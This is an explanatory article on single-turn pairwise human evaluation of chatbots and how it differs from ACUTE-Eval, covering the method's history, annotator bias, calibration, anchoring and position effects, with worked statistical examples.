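# Single-turn pairwise human evaluation of chatbots in the ACUTE-Eval style

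## What is single-turn pairwise evaluation, and how is it related to ACUTE-Eval?

Single-turn pairwise evaluation is a method for comparing chatbots. A human annotator reads one fixed conversation and two possible next replies, each from a different chatbot, then says which reply is better or answers a narrower question, such as which reply is more consistent with what came before. Researchers repeat this over many conversations and count how often each chatbot wins. The method has been common in research on neural chatbots since 2015, and papers that use it often present it as similar to ACUTE-Eval, a procedure from Li, Weston and Roller's *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019). The two are only partly alike, because annotators in ACUTE-Eval read two complete conversations. Li, Weston and Roller proposed ACUTE-Eval partly because they found single-turn comparison inadequate.

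### Why people judge open-ended chat

Some chatbots do tasks whose success a program can check, such as booking the right restaurant table. Casual conversation has no such result to check. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020), a survey of research on chatbots that can talk about anything, gives the example of "What are you doing tonight?", which has many good answers with hardly a word in common. This is a problem for automatic metrics such as BLEU, which score a reply by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference reply.

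Another common metric, perplexity, measures how well a model predicts the reference reply, but it doesn't measure the replies the model itself produces. Smith, Hsu and colleagues point out in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) that changing how a model selects words can change what people think of it while barely changing its perplexity. Researchers have also trained separate models to predict human ratings. But a developer can raise the predicted rating by having the chatbot send whichever reply the rating model scores highest, and people may not like that reply any better.

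So researchers ask people to judge chatbots. In 2022, Smith and colleagues still described human evaluation as the gold standard, but their main finding was that no single method works best everywhere.

### What the annotator sees

An invented item shows the parts of a single-turn comparison:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | A user tells the chatbot that she gave up meat in the spring. A few messages later she says her brother is coming to dinner on Saturday and asks what she should cook for the two of them. |
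| Reply A | "Mushroom risotto would be nice, and you can do most of the chopping before he arrives." |
| Reply B | "You can't go wrong with a roast chicken!" |
| Question | Which reply is more consistent with the conversation so far? |
| Answers | Reply A / Reply B / No difference |

Reply B is fluent and would be a good answer to the last message alone. An annotator has a reason to reject it only after reading the earlier message about meat. Neither chatbot took part in the earlier conversation. The researcher usually takes the context from a stored dialogue between two people, gives it to both systems, and shows the annotator their replies without names and in random order. The third answer is a tie, which some researchers label "neutral". Others leave it out so that the annotator has to choose one of the replies.

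Several other formats look much like this one, and their names are easy to mix up.

| Format | What the annotator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn pairwise evaluation | Reads one fixed context and two candidate next replies | A choice between two replies |
| Whole-dialogue comparison | Reads two complete conversations side by side | A choice between two chatbots |
| Interactive per-turn comparison | Chats live and picks one of two replies at every turn; the conversation continues from the chosen reply | A string of choices from one conversation |
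| Likert rating of a reply | Reads one reply in its context | A score, usually from 1 to 5 |
| Likert rating of a dialogue | Chats with one chatbot, or reads one conversation | A score for the whole conversation |

Smith and colleagues distinguish single-turn from per-turn evaluation. In their interactive per-turn comparison, a crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks online) chats with what appears to be one partner but is actually two models. After each of the worker's messages, both models reply, the worker picks one reply and writes down why, and the chat continues from the chosen reply until each side has spoken six times. Every worker therefore has a different conversation. In a single-turn study, the context of each item is fixed, so several annotators can judge the same item.

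Likert ratings of whole dialogues were the main alternative when ACUTE-Eval appeared. In a typical study, *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019), crowdworkers chatted with a model for six turns and then answered eight questions about it, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4.

### From a list of 200 questions to a shared platform

*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) reports an early and much-cited single-turn comparison. Vinyals and Le trained a neural network on film subtitles to predict the next line of dialogue, then compared it with CleverBot, a popular chatbot that they describe as rule-based. They picked 200 questions, collected one answer from each system, and asked four people which they preferred, with ties allowed. A result counted when three of the four agreed. The neural model won 97 questions and CleverBot won 60, while 20 were ties and the judges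 disagreed on the remaining 23. In one of those disagreements, the systems were asked what thirty plus forty makes, and the neural model answered "Sixty?" while CleverBot asked what they should talk about.

A win rate, the share of judgments that favour one system, depends on whether ties and disagreements are counted, so researchers need to explain how they calculated it. The neural model won 48.5 percent of all 200 questions, but 62 percent when ties and disagreements are excluded.

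*A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses* (2015) used the same format that month on a larger scale. Five annotators answered the question "Which is better?" for each pair of replies, drawn from a test set of 2,114 items. When both systems produced identical replies, the researchers did not show the pair to annotators and gave each system half a point.

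Three papers with Jiwei Li as first author (a different Li from the Margaret Li of ACUTE-Eval) then helped make pairwise judgment common in the field. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) proposed a method to make chatbots give fewer generic replies such as "I don't know". Five judges compared each pair of replies for 1,000 Twitter messages and could declare a tie. They were told to prefer the reply more specific to the message, which was the quality the method was meant to improve, so the result is better evidence about specificity than about quality in general.

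Li, Weston and Roller cite *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016) as one of two examples of single-turn pairwise evaluation, though its design was a little different. The researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot that imitates a particular speaker gives consistent answers, which can't be judged from one answer. They therefore wrote pairs of related questions, such as which country and which city the speaker lives in. "England" and "London" are consistent, while "UK" and "Chicago" are not. Judges saw four answers at once, two from each system, and said which system was more consistent and whether clearly or only somewhat so. Each judgment thus already covered more than one reply per system.

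By 2019 the format was familiar, but results from different papers were hard to compare. In *ChatEval*, Sedoc, Ippolito and colleagues (2019) attributed much of this difficulty to the Vinyals and Le model, which had never been made public. Nearly every research group built its own version as a baseline, and none of the versions that Sedoc and colleagues trained or found online matched the original in human judgments. It was also rare for papers to publish the prompts they used.

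Sedoc and colleagues built ChatEval to address this problem. The website has a shared set of prompts and open evaluation code. A researcher uploads a chatbot's replies to the standard prompts and chooses which earlier systems to compare it with. Crowdworkers then see a prompt of one or more utterances with two replies, and pick the better reply or a tie. With three workers per prompt and a cent per judgment, 200 prompts cost $7.20 including fees. The prompt sets include the original 200 questions from Vinyals and Le, though Sedoc and colleagues found that some of these barely distinguish between chatbots. For example, asking a bot to say something about its parents was a useful test, but telling it that one's name is David and then asking it for the name was not.

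### How ACUTE-Eval works

Whole-dialogue comparison also predates ACUTE-Eval. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), the third of the Jiwei Li papers, judges compared two systems on single replies and on simulated five-turn conversations. The new system won 40 percent of the single-reply comparisons and lost 36 percent, but it won 72 percent of the conversation comparisons and lost 12 percent. Its designers had trained it to keep a conversation going, which hardly showed in single replies. See and colleagues later had crowdworkers read two complete chats and choose the more interesting chatbot, after ratings on a scale had shown no clear difference. Li and colleagues say that ACUTE-Eval expands on this last test, which two of them, Weston and Roller, had worked on.

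ACUTE-Eval starts with a set of finished conversations for each chatbot. In the standard version, these are conversations between people and the bots. In the cheaper version, self-chat, each bot plays both speakers, and people are involved only in the judging. When Li and colleagues ranked seven chatbots and a human group on how engaging they were, the two versions gave much the same order. The exception was a model from the company Hugging Face, which came last in self-chat because its conversations with itself quickly degenerated. Li and colleagues therefore recommend self-chat for early experiments, with some care.

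The annotator then sees two conversations side by side, one from each chatbot. The chatbots appear in colour and their partners in grey, because annotators should not judge a chatbot by its partner. One question with two possible answers appears below the conversations, for example "Which speaker sounds more human?" The researchers tested different phrasings to find the one that produced the most agreement among annotators. Annotators cannot choose a tie, and the instructions strongly encourage them to write a short reason for their choice.

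To catch careless workers, the researchers first show each worker a control pair with a known answer, in which one conversation is between two people and the other is between a person and a weak chatbot. They discard all judgments from anyone who fails to prefer the human conversation or never gives a reason. They limit how many pairs one worker may judge, because early trials gave repeatable results only when no single worker had much influence. They also show each pair of conversations at most once, to spread the judgments over as many different conversations as possible.

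The last step is a binomial test, which gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each judgment were a fair coin toss. With 100 judgments, a result of 61 to 39 passes the customary 5 percent threshold and 60 to 40 just misses it. The test assumes that the judgments are independent, which is another reason to cap the number per person, since thirty choices by one person with unusual taste all reflect that same taste.

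ACUTE-Eval requires researchers to collect conversations before evaluators can compare them, which can make a study of many new systems more expensive, as *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* acknowledges. However, researchers can reuse old conversations, so they can compare a new chatbot with last year's without running last year's again. Other researchers have also obtained similar results with the procedure. *LEGOEval* (2021), which presents a separate toolkit for such studies, reports that 72 percent of 114 judgments favoured Facebook's BlenderBot over Google's Meena as the more engaging partner, compared with 75 percent in the original BlenderBot paper, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020).

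### What "similar to ACUTE-Eval" means

Li and colleagues begin their paper by criticizing the two most common methods of the time, Likert rating after a conversation and single-turn pairwise evaluation. They say the second is quick and cheap, and because annotators choose between two responses instead of giving scores, it doesn't matter if some score more harshly than others. But they argue that it misses problems that take more than one turn to appear, such as a chatbot repeating itself. ACUTE-Eval was designed to keep the pairwise choice but have annotators compare whole conversations.

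Researchers have since cited it for studies without that addition. In *Attribute Controlled Dialogue Prompting*, Liu, Rashid and colleagues (2023) collected 900 judgments on single replies. They call their method "similar to ACUTE-Eval" and cite the original paper and *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. Both papers describe comparisons of complete dialogues, and *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* names single-turn evaluation as one of the methods that ACUTE-Eval improves on. Liu and colleagues say they chose their method to avoid annotator bias in numerical scores. The citation is fair on that point, because Li, Weston and Roller acknowledge that single-turn comparison has this advantage, but the two procedures are not alike in other respects.

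*Reason first, then respond* (2021) uses the name "Acute Eval" for a comparison of two replies. The researchers wanted to compare systems that answer factual questions in the middle of a chat. They took a stored dialogue, added a question beginning with "By the way", and showed crowdworkers two copies that differed only in the final answer. They say they followed the 2019 set-up closely, and they did keep much of it, including the side-by-side display and the written reasons. One worker wrote "They both were fine i just like 2s response better", which suggests that workers could not choose a tie.

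"ACUTE-Eval style" usually means that annotators choose between two systems instead of scoring them, and that they answer a focused question about one quality. Single-turn evaluations don't show annotators the whole dialogue, and they often drop other parts of ACUTE-Eval too. Liu and colleagues report a "neutral" category, so their annotators did not have to choose, and they describe neither a control pair nor a limit on judgments per person. Some of these differences matter less in their case because their annotators were researchers and graduate students, not anonymous crowdworkers.

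Losing the dialogue matters more, because the evidence for ACUTE-Eval comes from people reading full conversations, including in the tests where it separated chatbots that Likert ratings could not. The questions also have to change. ACUTE-Eval annotators answer "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", which Smith and colleagues reworded for individual replies as "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" Annotators then have to guess about a long conversation from a line or two, instead of judging a speaker whose whole chat they have read.

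Some studies use the single-turn format without the ACUTE-Eval name. In *CEM* (2021), a study of chatbots that respond to people's feelings, three crowdworkers judged each of 100 pairs of replies on coherence, empathy and informativeness. They could choose a tie, though the instructions discouraged it. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) uses nearly the same item, with a context, two candidate replies and a choice of A, B or tie on each of five criteria, but its instructions are addressed to a language model instead of a human annotator.

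## Why ask people to choose between two replies instead of scoring each one?

Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid annotator bias, a stable tendency that shifts one annotator's judgments for reasons other than the quality asked about. The simplest form is an offset, where one person gives most replies a 4 and another rarely gives the same replies more than a 3.

Some annotators score more generously than others. Asking each person to choose between two replies removes this offset, but so does having each person score both. The offset alone therefore doesn't justify asking for a choice. The other arguments concern what annotators saw earlier and how well people compare things. Experiments with chatbots have produced conflicting results on whether choosing detects more differences than scoring.

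### How a generous annotator can reverse a result

In Kulikov and Miller's *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018), 41 crowdworkers held about 200 conversations and scored each from 1 to 4. Some talked to another person, and the rest talked to a chatbot that used one of three methods to select its words. Even among workers who talked to the same version of the chatbot, some gave clearly higher scores than others. Kulikov and Miller therefore treated each score as a sum:

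score = quality of the chatbot + offset of the annotator + noise

An annotator's offset is the same for every chatbot they score. Noise is everything that varies from one score to the next, such as a lapse of attention or an unusually good conversation.

Suppose chatbot A has a true quality of 3.5 on a five-point scale and chatbot B has 3.0. A harsh annotator scores everything 0.8 too low and a lenient one scores everything 0.8 too high. Leaving noise aside, their average scores would be:

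| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh annotator | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Lenient annotator | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.5 |

If the harsh annotator scores only A and the lenient one scores only B, A gets 2.7 and B gets 3.8, so the worse chatbot seems to lead by more than a point. If either annotator scores both, A leads by the true difference of 0.5. The offset is part of both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

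A's score − B's score = (A's quality − B's quality) + (noise in A's score − noise in B's score)

In this model, an annotator who chooses between A and B reports only whether the difference is above or below zero, so the offset can't affect the choice.

Collecting more scores doesn't help much if they come from the same few people. Suppose five annotators give A 100 scores and five others give B 100 scores, and that offsets and noise both have a standard deviation of one point, as Kulikov and Miller assumed in their model. The noise nearly averages out, but each chatbot's average still includes the average offset of only five people. The worse chatbot would score higher in about 22 percent of such studies. This would almost never happen if the same five people scored both chatbots. It would happen in fewer than 1 percent of studies if each chatbot had 100 different annotators who gave one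 score each.

### Scoring both replies also removes the offset

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this matters in machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in translations from English into German and Chinese, and the researchers converted the marks into scores. Some translators were harsher than others, apparently because they disagreed about which errors were minor and which were major. Three translators marked each translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by drawing from nearly 140,000 ratings. They checked how often two studies with the same design agreed about which systems were better.

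In the German data, rankings were about twice as stable when one person scored every system's translation of the same text as when the researchers assigned translations without restriction. Giving each person an equal number of translations from every system, but of different texts, generally helped less. That arrangement is enough to cancel out a person's consistent harshness or leniency, so the extra gain from using the same text suggests that people's harshness also varied from text to text. People in this study saw and scored one translation at a time and never chose between two, so the improvement came entirely from how the translations were assigned.

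In a single-turn pairwise evaluation, the same person judges both replies to the same context, which cancels out some of that person's habits but not all of them. An annotator who likes short answers will favour the briefer chatbot whether choosing or scoring, and only other annotators with different tastes can balance this out. Habits that come from the display, such as favouring the reply on the left, also still affect the results.

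Asking annotators to choose prevents differences in how much of the scale they use from affecting the result. When annotators score both replies, someone who gives them a 1 and a 5 affects the average difference four times as much as someone who gives them a 3 and a 4. When they choose instead, each person's choice counts equally.

However, a choice doesn't record how much better one reply is, even when the difference is large. In the example above, with noise of one point in each score, annotators would pick A about 64 percent of the time. Because those choices contain less information than the scores behind them, more pairs are needed. When noise follows a bell curve and the true difference is small, a test that uses only the direction of each difference needs about 157 pairs to match a test that uses the full differences from 100 pairs. Real annotators round their scores to whole numbers,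 which somewhat reduces the advantage of scoring.

So choosing is more efficient than scoring both replies only if people are more reliable when they compare the replies directly. In this model, the noise variance would have to fall by more than about a third.

### Do people compare better than they score?

Experiments in psychology suggest that people are better at comparing two items than at labelling one on its own. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews studies in which people learn labels for a set of tones, lengths or tastes that differ in only one respect, then try to name each item when it is presented alone. Their best performance is equivalent to naming between four and five levels of loudness, or about three of saltiness, without error. Yet people can tell two neighbouring items apart almost perfectly when those are the only two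 in the set. Once they can tell neighbours apart, spacing the items further apart hardly improves their naming. *A sequential model of two-choice intensity identification* describes the same contrast: people can name only a handful of levels but can potentially distinguish hundreds in direct comparison.

Scoring a reply from 1 to 5 resembles the naming task, and choosing between two replies resembles telling two tones apart. But unlike the tones in these experiments, which differ in one respect and have a correct label, replies differ in many respects at once. An annotator comparing a funny reply with an informative one has to decide how much each quality matters, which may be no easier than scoring each reply.

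Psychologists disagree about why naming is hard. Stewart and colleagues propose that people have no lasting internal scale and judge each item by its difference from the previous one. Laming (2023), in *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, also argues that people compare each item with the one before. Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested this idea by showing people lines one at a time and asking how much each differed in length from the last. People did poorly, and their errors followed a different pattern from those in the naming task, so Guest and colleagues concluded that naming doesn't depend on such comparisons. Whichever explanation is right, people are much better at telling two items apart than at naming one. Annotators who see two replies side by side also don't have to compare one of them from memory.

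Santhanam and Shaikh's *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) compared four formats for judging chatbot replies. A separate group of 40 crowdworkers used each format to judge the readability and coherence of replies from three chatbots in 50 conversations. One group used a six-point scale, and another ranked the replies from best to worst. The other two groups gave each reply a number relative to a reference reply written by a person. The reference always had a value of 100 in one of these groups, and a program calculated its value in the other.

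Santhanam and Shaikh measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect reliability. One version leaves out constant differences in how generously annotators score, while in the other those differences lower the format's measured reliability.

| Format | Readability, offsets ignored | Readability, offsets counted | Coherence, offsets ignored | Coherence, offsets counted |
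|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Number relative to 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Number relative to a calculated value | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Ranking replies works better than scoring them on a six-point scale when offsets count, meaning that some annotators give higher scores overall than others. Rankings have no offsets because every annotator hands out the same set of places. When offsets are ignored, ranking is no better than the scale, but it should have kept its lead if comparing replies made people's judgments less noisy. The annotators ranked three replies at a time, so the result might have been different for a choice between two.

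The most reliable format, in which annotators give scores relative to a reference fixed at 100, comes from RankME, which Novikova, Dušek and Rieser published in 2018. Annotators see the outputs of several systems together but score each one separately on an open-ended scale. According to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), this made ratings significantly more consistent than other methods. So seeing the alternatives side by side may help people even when they don't have to choose between them.

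But RankME didn't reveal every difference. In *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018), crowdworkers used it to compare 21 systems that turn structured data into sentences, five at a time. After 2,979 such comparisons for overall quality, one system was the clear winner, but the next 11 were statistically indistinguishable.

The high reliability of reference-based scores may be partly due to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on one piece of information. In Santhanam and Shaikh's study, scores for readability and coherence had a correlation of 0.79 when the reference was fixed at 100, but only 0.1 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that workers anchored on the number 100. Workers who keep their scores close to the same number will agree with each other, whatever they think of the replies.

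### Earlier systems and changing groups of annotators

In the ACUTE-Eval paper, Li and colleagues also argue against Likert ratings because of anchoring, where the first systems an annotator evaluates affect the scores for later ones. An average of 3.2 in one paper therefore can't be compared with 3.2 in another, so researchers comparing a new chatbot with an old one have to collect new ratings for both.

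The naming experiments show a similar effect on a smaller scale. People's answers shift towards the previous item and slightly away from earlier ones. If ratings of chatbot replies work the same way, a mediocre reply will get a different score after a terrible reply than after an excellent one. Two replies shown together follow the same earlier items, so any shift that affects both equally cancels out, just as an offset does.

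Groups of annotators can also differ in how high they tend to score. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) cites a competition in which Amazon employees rated chatbots 20 percent lower on average than ordinary users did, although the two groups' scores correlated at 0.93. Testing some chatbots on employees and others on users would have unfairly favored the chatbots rated by users.

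Even the same platform doesn't always supply the same kind of workers. Ji and colleagues ran one study twice on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with nearly 250 workers each time. The share who passed a quality check fell from 69.5 percent in the first run to 56 percent in the second.

If everyone judges both chatbots, a harsher group of judges can't favour either one, but a group with different tastes still can. One drawback of choices is that a win rate, unlike a score, always depends on the opponent. A chatbot that wins 60 percent of its comparisons may be good, or its opponent may be terrible. The number of possible pairings also grows quickly as systems are added. Li and colleagues needed 28 pairings for seven chatbots and one human group, and 21 systems would need 210.

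### Which method finds more differences?

Li and colleagues compared ACUTE-Eval with Likert ratings by counting how many pairs of chatbots differed significantly at the 5 percent level under each method. They took the Likert results from earlier papers on two chat tasks. In PersonaChat, each speaker has a persona (a short list of personal facts) and tries to get to know the other. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one speaker knows a topic well and the other wants to learn about it.

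| Task and question | Pairings with Likert results | Significant with Likert | Significant with ACUTE-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, engagingness | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| PersonaChat, interestingness | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PersonaChat, humanness | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PersonaChat, engagingness, self-chats | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| PersonaChat, engagingness, human–bot chats | 9 | 5 | 3 |

They also compared two closely matched chatbots on PersonaChat, estimating the chance of a significant result for each hour of annotators' work. Likert ratings failed to tell the two chatbots apart. ACUTE-Eval succeeded, and needed less annotator time with self-chats than with human–bot chats.

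These results favour ACUTE-Eval overall, but the two PersonaChat results for engagingness make it hard to attribute this advantage to the choice format. In both versions, annotators chose between two chatbots by answering the same question. Only the conversations differed, yet the number of significant pairings went from three to nine. With conversations between people and bots, which are closer to what the Likert annotators had judged, choices revealed fewer differences than scores did.

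The methods also used different judges. People who had just chatted with the system gave the Likert scores, while ACUTE-Eval used readers who had not taken part in the chats, along with carefully tested questions and a check for careless workers.

ACUTE-Eval produced eight significant results on Wizard of Wikipedia and the Likert scale six, but the two methods also disagreed on one comparison. On the Likert scale, human partners scored 1.2 points higher than a chatbot that picked ready-made replies without looking anything up, one of the larger gaps on that scale. ACUTE-Eval readers were almost evenly split, with 48 percent preferring the humans. One possible reason is that ready-made replies, which are usually sentences that people once wrote, look better to a reader than to someone waiting for an answer to their own question.

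Finch, Finch and Choi's *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) is a more controlled comparison, and it favours scoring. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, then workers from a single annotation company judged them in several ways. For whole-dialogue comparison, workers compared pairs of conversations on eight qualities, such as consistency, relevance and overall quality, and could answer "neither" if they saw no difference. Workers also scored the same qualities from 1 to 5, both for each conversation (dialogue Likert) and for each chatbot message (turn Likert).

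Four chatbots make six pairings, so with eight qualities each method could find up to 48 differences. Finch and colleagues had 32 pairs of conversations for each pairing of chatbots, and they limited the other methods to 32 conversations per chatbot to match. At the 5 percent significance level, whole-dialogue comparison found 6 differences, dialogue Likert found 18 and turn Likert found 26. For each method, about two or three differences would appear by chance even if the chatbots were identical. The order of the methods is the same at the 1 percent and 10 percent levels.

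Choosing did poorly partly because the sample was small. With 32 choices, a chatbot has to win at least 23, or 72 percent, to pass the 5 percent significance threshold, and ties leave even fewer choices to test. The largest majority in the 28 engagingness pairings that Li and colleagues tested with human–bot chats was 71 percent. Choosing can detect only large majorities at this sample size, but it may still work well with several hundred judgments.

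Turn Likert had its own advantage, which was that it collected more scores. Each conversation contained about 15 chatbot messages, so 32 conversations produced nearly 500 scores per quality for each chatbot. This took workers a median of 19.9 minutes per conversation, compared with 4.4 minutes for whole-dialogue comparison. Dialogue Likert is fairer to compare with choosing, since it needed only one score per quality for each conversation. It took 2.8 minutes and still found three times as many differences as choosing.

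Finch and colleagues did not test single-turn comparison. A controlled test needs two replies to the same conversation history, but each conversation between a student and a chatbot had a different history. Turn Likert's success shows that people can find differences in individual messages, but it does not show whether they would find more by choosing between two of them.

### Correcting the scores instead

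Researchers who prefer scores can try to remove the offset afterwards. Kulikov and Miller did this with Bayesian calibration, which estimates every chatbot's quality and every annotator's offset at the same time. The method first assumes that a chatbot's average quality could lie anywhere on the scale and that offsets are centred on zero. It then finds the combinations of qualities and offsets that would make the observed scores likely. If one worker gives low scores to every partner, most of the effect is included in the estimate of that worker's offset.

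The correction widened the gap between two methods of choosing words from 0.11 to 0.40 points. The score for always taking the likeliest next word fell from 2.56 to 2.30, while the score for beam search, which tracks several possible replies at once, rose from 2.67 to 2.70. A more elaborate version of beam search had scored highest before the correction, at 2.80, but dropped to 2.67. The remaining difference between the two versions of beam search was far smaller than the uncertainty in each score, which was roughly 0.25 points.

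Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, used the same correction to test a method that stops a chatbot from contradicting its persona. People held 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot and scored how well it had represented its persona. The improved version scored 2.34 and the original 2.11. After correction the scores were 2.38 and 2.21, each with an uncertainty of 0.26, so the result was inconclusive. People also marked individual messages as contradictory, and here the correction widened the gap. Before correction, the share of contradictory messages was 19 percent for the improved version and 23 percent for the original. The corrected estimates were 16 and 25 percent.

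Calibration only works if annotators overlap in the chatbots they score. If the harsh annotator in the earlier example scores only A and the lenient one scores only B, there is no way to tell from the scores whether A is worse or its annotator is harsher. The calculation will still produce an answer, but it will depend on the starting assumptions. Kulikov and Miller's version also assumes that each person's offset stays constant and that everyone uses an equally wide range of the scale.

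Ji and colleagues used a simpler correction and a much finer scale. Workers chatted with a bot for at least ten messages, then moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting." The researchers subtracted the worker's average from each score and divided the result by the worker's standard deviation. A worker who gave 20, 40 and 60 would then have the same corrected scores as one who gave 50, 70 and 90. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in how much of the scale people use, which the usual offset model ignores. The correction is only fair if workers meet a similar mix of chatbots, because subtracting the average of a worker who happened to get the best ones would also remove some of the credit those chatbots earned.

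To catch careless workers, Ji and colleagues included a deliberately broken chatbot among the six that each worker talked to. It gave random replies with some of the words swapped for others. If a worker's scores for it were not significantly lower than for the normal chatbots, the researchers discarded all of that worker's ratings. This check doesn't require workers to agree with one another or with a correct answer, but it removed 450 of the 1,525 conversations in the first run.

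A repeat of the whole study gave the ten chatbots overall scores that correlated at 0.969 with those from the first run. This is strong evidence that scores can be repeatable when researchers control quality and correct for differences between workers. But the chatbots ranged from fairly good to very poor, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The two runs led to the same conclusion about significance at the 5 percent level for 82 percent of chatbot pairs. For ratings of how robotic the chatbots seemed, the correlation was only 0.646.

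Riley and colleagues found that standardising each person's scores in this way helped most when the original design was weak, because people had not scored all systems on the same texts or because a few people had done most of the scoring. With a good design it still tended to help, but often only a little.

### Choosing and scoring with stronger chatbots

All these experiments with people used chatbots far weaker than current ones, and the two formats might compare differently with better replies. If two replies both deserve a 5, scores can't separate them, but an annotator who has to choose may still notice that one is better. If the replies are almost equally good, though, many choices will be nearly random, and researchers will need more of them.

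Recent work has added little direct evidence on this point. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) only cites earlier work for the claim that annotators often agree more when they choose, because the task is simpler. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural replies sound in 47 languages, compared formats, but with language models as judges. The models scored replies much more reliably when they saw two together than when they saw one at a time, even when the single replies came with three graded examples. As with RankME, the judges still gave scores, so the benefit came from seeing both replies.

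In some current single-turn pairwise evaluations, annotators give more than a plain choice. In *HEART* (2026), which compares people and language models in emotional support conversations, annotators read two replies to the same dialogue history, mark their preference on a five-point scale, and give a reason. The scale keeps some information about the size of the difference between the replies.

*Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, combines both formats. Annotators first score each of two replies from 1 to 5, then say whether one is much better, slightly better or tied with the other. A tie counts as half a win. An evaluation with 800 items involves about 65 annotators on average, which limits the influence of any one person's taste. The developers found that giving strong preferences more weight than slight ones did not change the models' ranking. They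 kept the finer options because these helped annotators feel confident in their answers.

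## Which biases remain when annotators only have to choose?

Asking annotators only to choose removes biases in how they use a rating scale, but not biases in what they like. A harsh annotator is equally harsh on both replies, so the harshness doesn't affect the choice, whereas a preference for long replies favors the longer one. If most annotators share this preference and one chatbot always writes more, that chatbot has an advantage on every item. Recruiting more annotators with the same preference makes the wrong result look more certain without removing the bias.

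In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues measured the agreeableness of 195 people who had talked to an experimental chatbot, and found that more agreeable people gave higher ratings. These people may have had better conversations, but Papangelis and colleagues think it more likely that agreeable people rate more generously. Someone who is equally generous to both replies in a pair will still choose the one they prefer.

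Anchoring can also change numerical ratings, which annotators don't give when they only have to choose. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, had 77 crowdworkers rate chatbot replies on an open-ended scale. Some workers saw a reference reply with a value of 100, and others saw no reference. When workers rated readability and coherence on the same screen, the average rating was 72.94 with the reference and 58.92 without it. The gap was smaller when they rated them on separate screens, with averages of 69.02 and 61.25. The experiment can't show whether the number or the reference text caused the increase.

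Choosing can also make a bias in preference look larger than it is. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but one writes longer replies, and annotators all like length enough to raise its average score by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. If each judgment of a reply has noise of one point, the wordier chatbot will win 56 percent of choices. If the annotators are more consistent and the noise falls to 0.1 points, it will win 92 percent, even though the bias is the same size.

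### Position on the screen

Annotators may favour the reply they read last because they remember it better, or click the same side out of habit. Experiments with people suggest that these effects are usually small.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected judgments from three to five annotators for most pairs of replies. The second reply won 41.6 percent of pairs and the first won 36.5 percent, with no overall preference in the rest. Of the pairs with a winner, the second reply won about 53 percent. The data can't rule out that stronger models wrote more of the second replies, which would explain this lead. Randomising the order would have prevented this uncertainty.

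Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, balanced the order of the replies. They analysed ratings from 94 people who read or listened to pairs of replies, one after the other. The second reply scored about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between reading and listening. The effect may differ when both replies are on the screen together.

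Another way to measure position bias is to show the same pair twice with the order reversed. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of replies in several languages, did this for 10 percent of its comparisons. People gave the same verdict more than 90 percent of the time on average, and some of the changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, so position decided fewer than a tenth of the judgments.

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), crowdworkers saw each pair in both orders and chose the position they favoured more both times for 20 percent of pairs. Random guessing would pick the first position both times in about 25 percent of pairs, and the second position both times in another 25 percent. The 20 percent could therefore reflect position bias or guessing between similar replies. Comparing the figures for the two positions would help distinguish these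 explanations, because guessing should produce about the same figure for each.

Randomising the order of the replies prevents position bias from favouring either system. If the second position wins 53 percent of the time between equally good replies, a system that always comes second will appear 3 points better than it should. With random order, the error will be less than 1 point even if chance puts the system second in 60 percent of pairs.

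However, judgments based on position still hide real differences. Suppose one chatbot deserves to win 70 percent of comparisons, but position alone decides 20 percent of judgments. With balanced order, half of those judgments go to each chatbot:

win rate = 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 70% = 66%

The result moves towards 50 percent, so researchers need about 56 percent more judgments to detect the difference equally well. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the same effect in language-model judges, and the arithmetic also applies to people.

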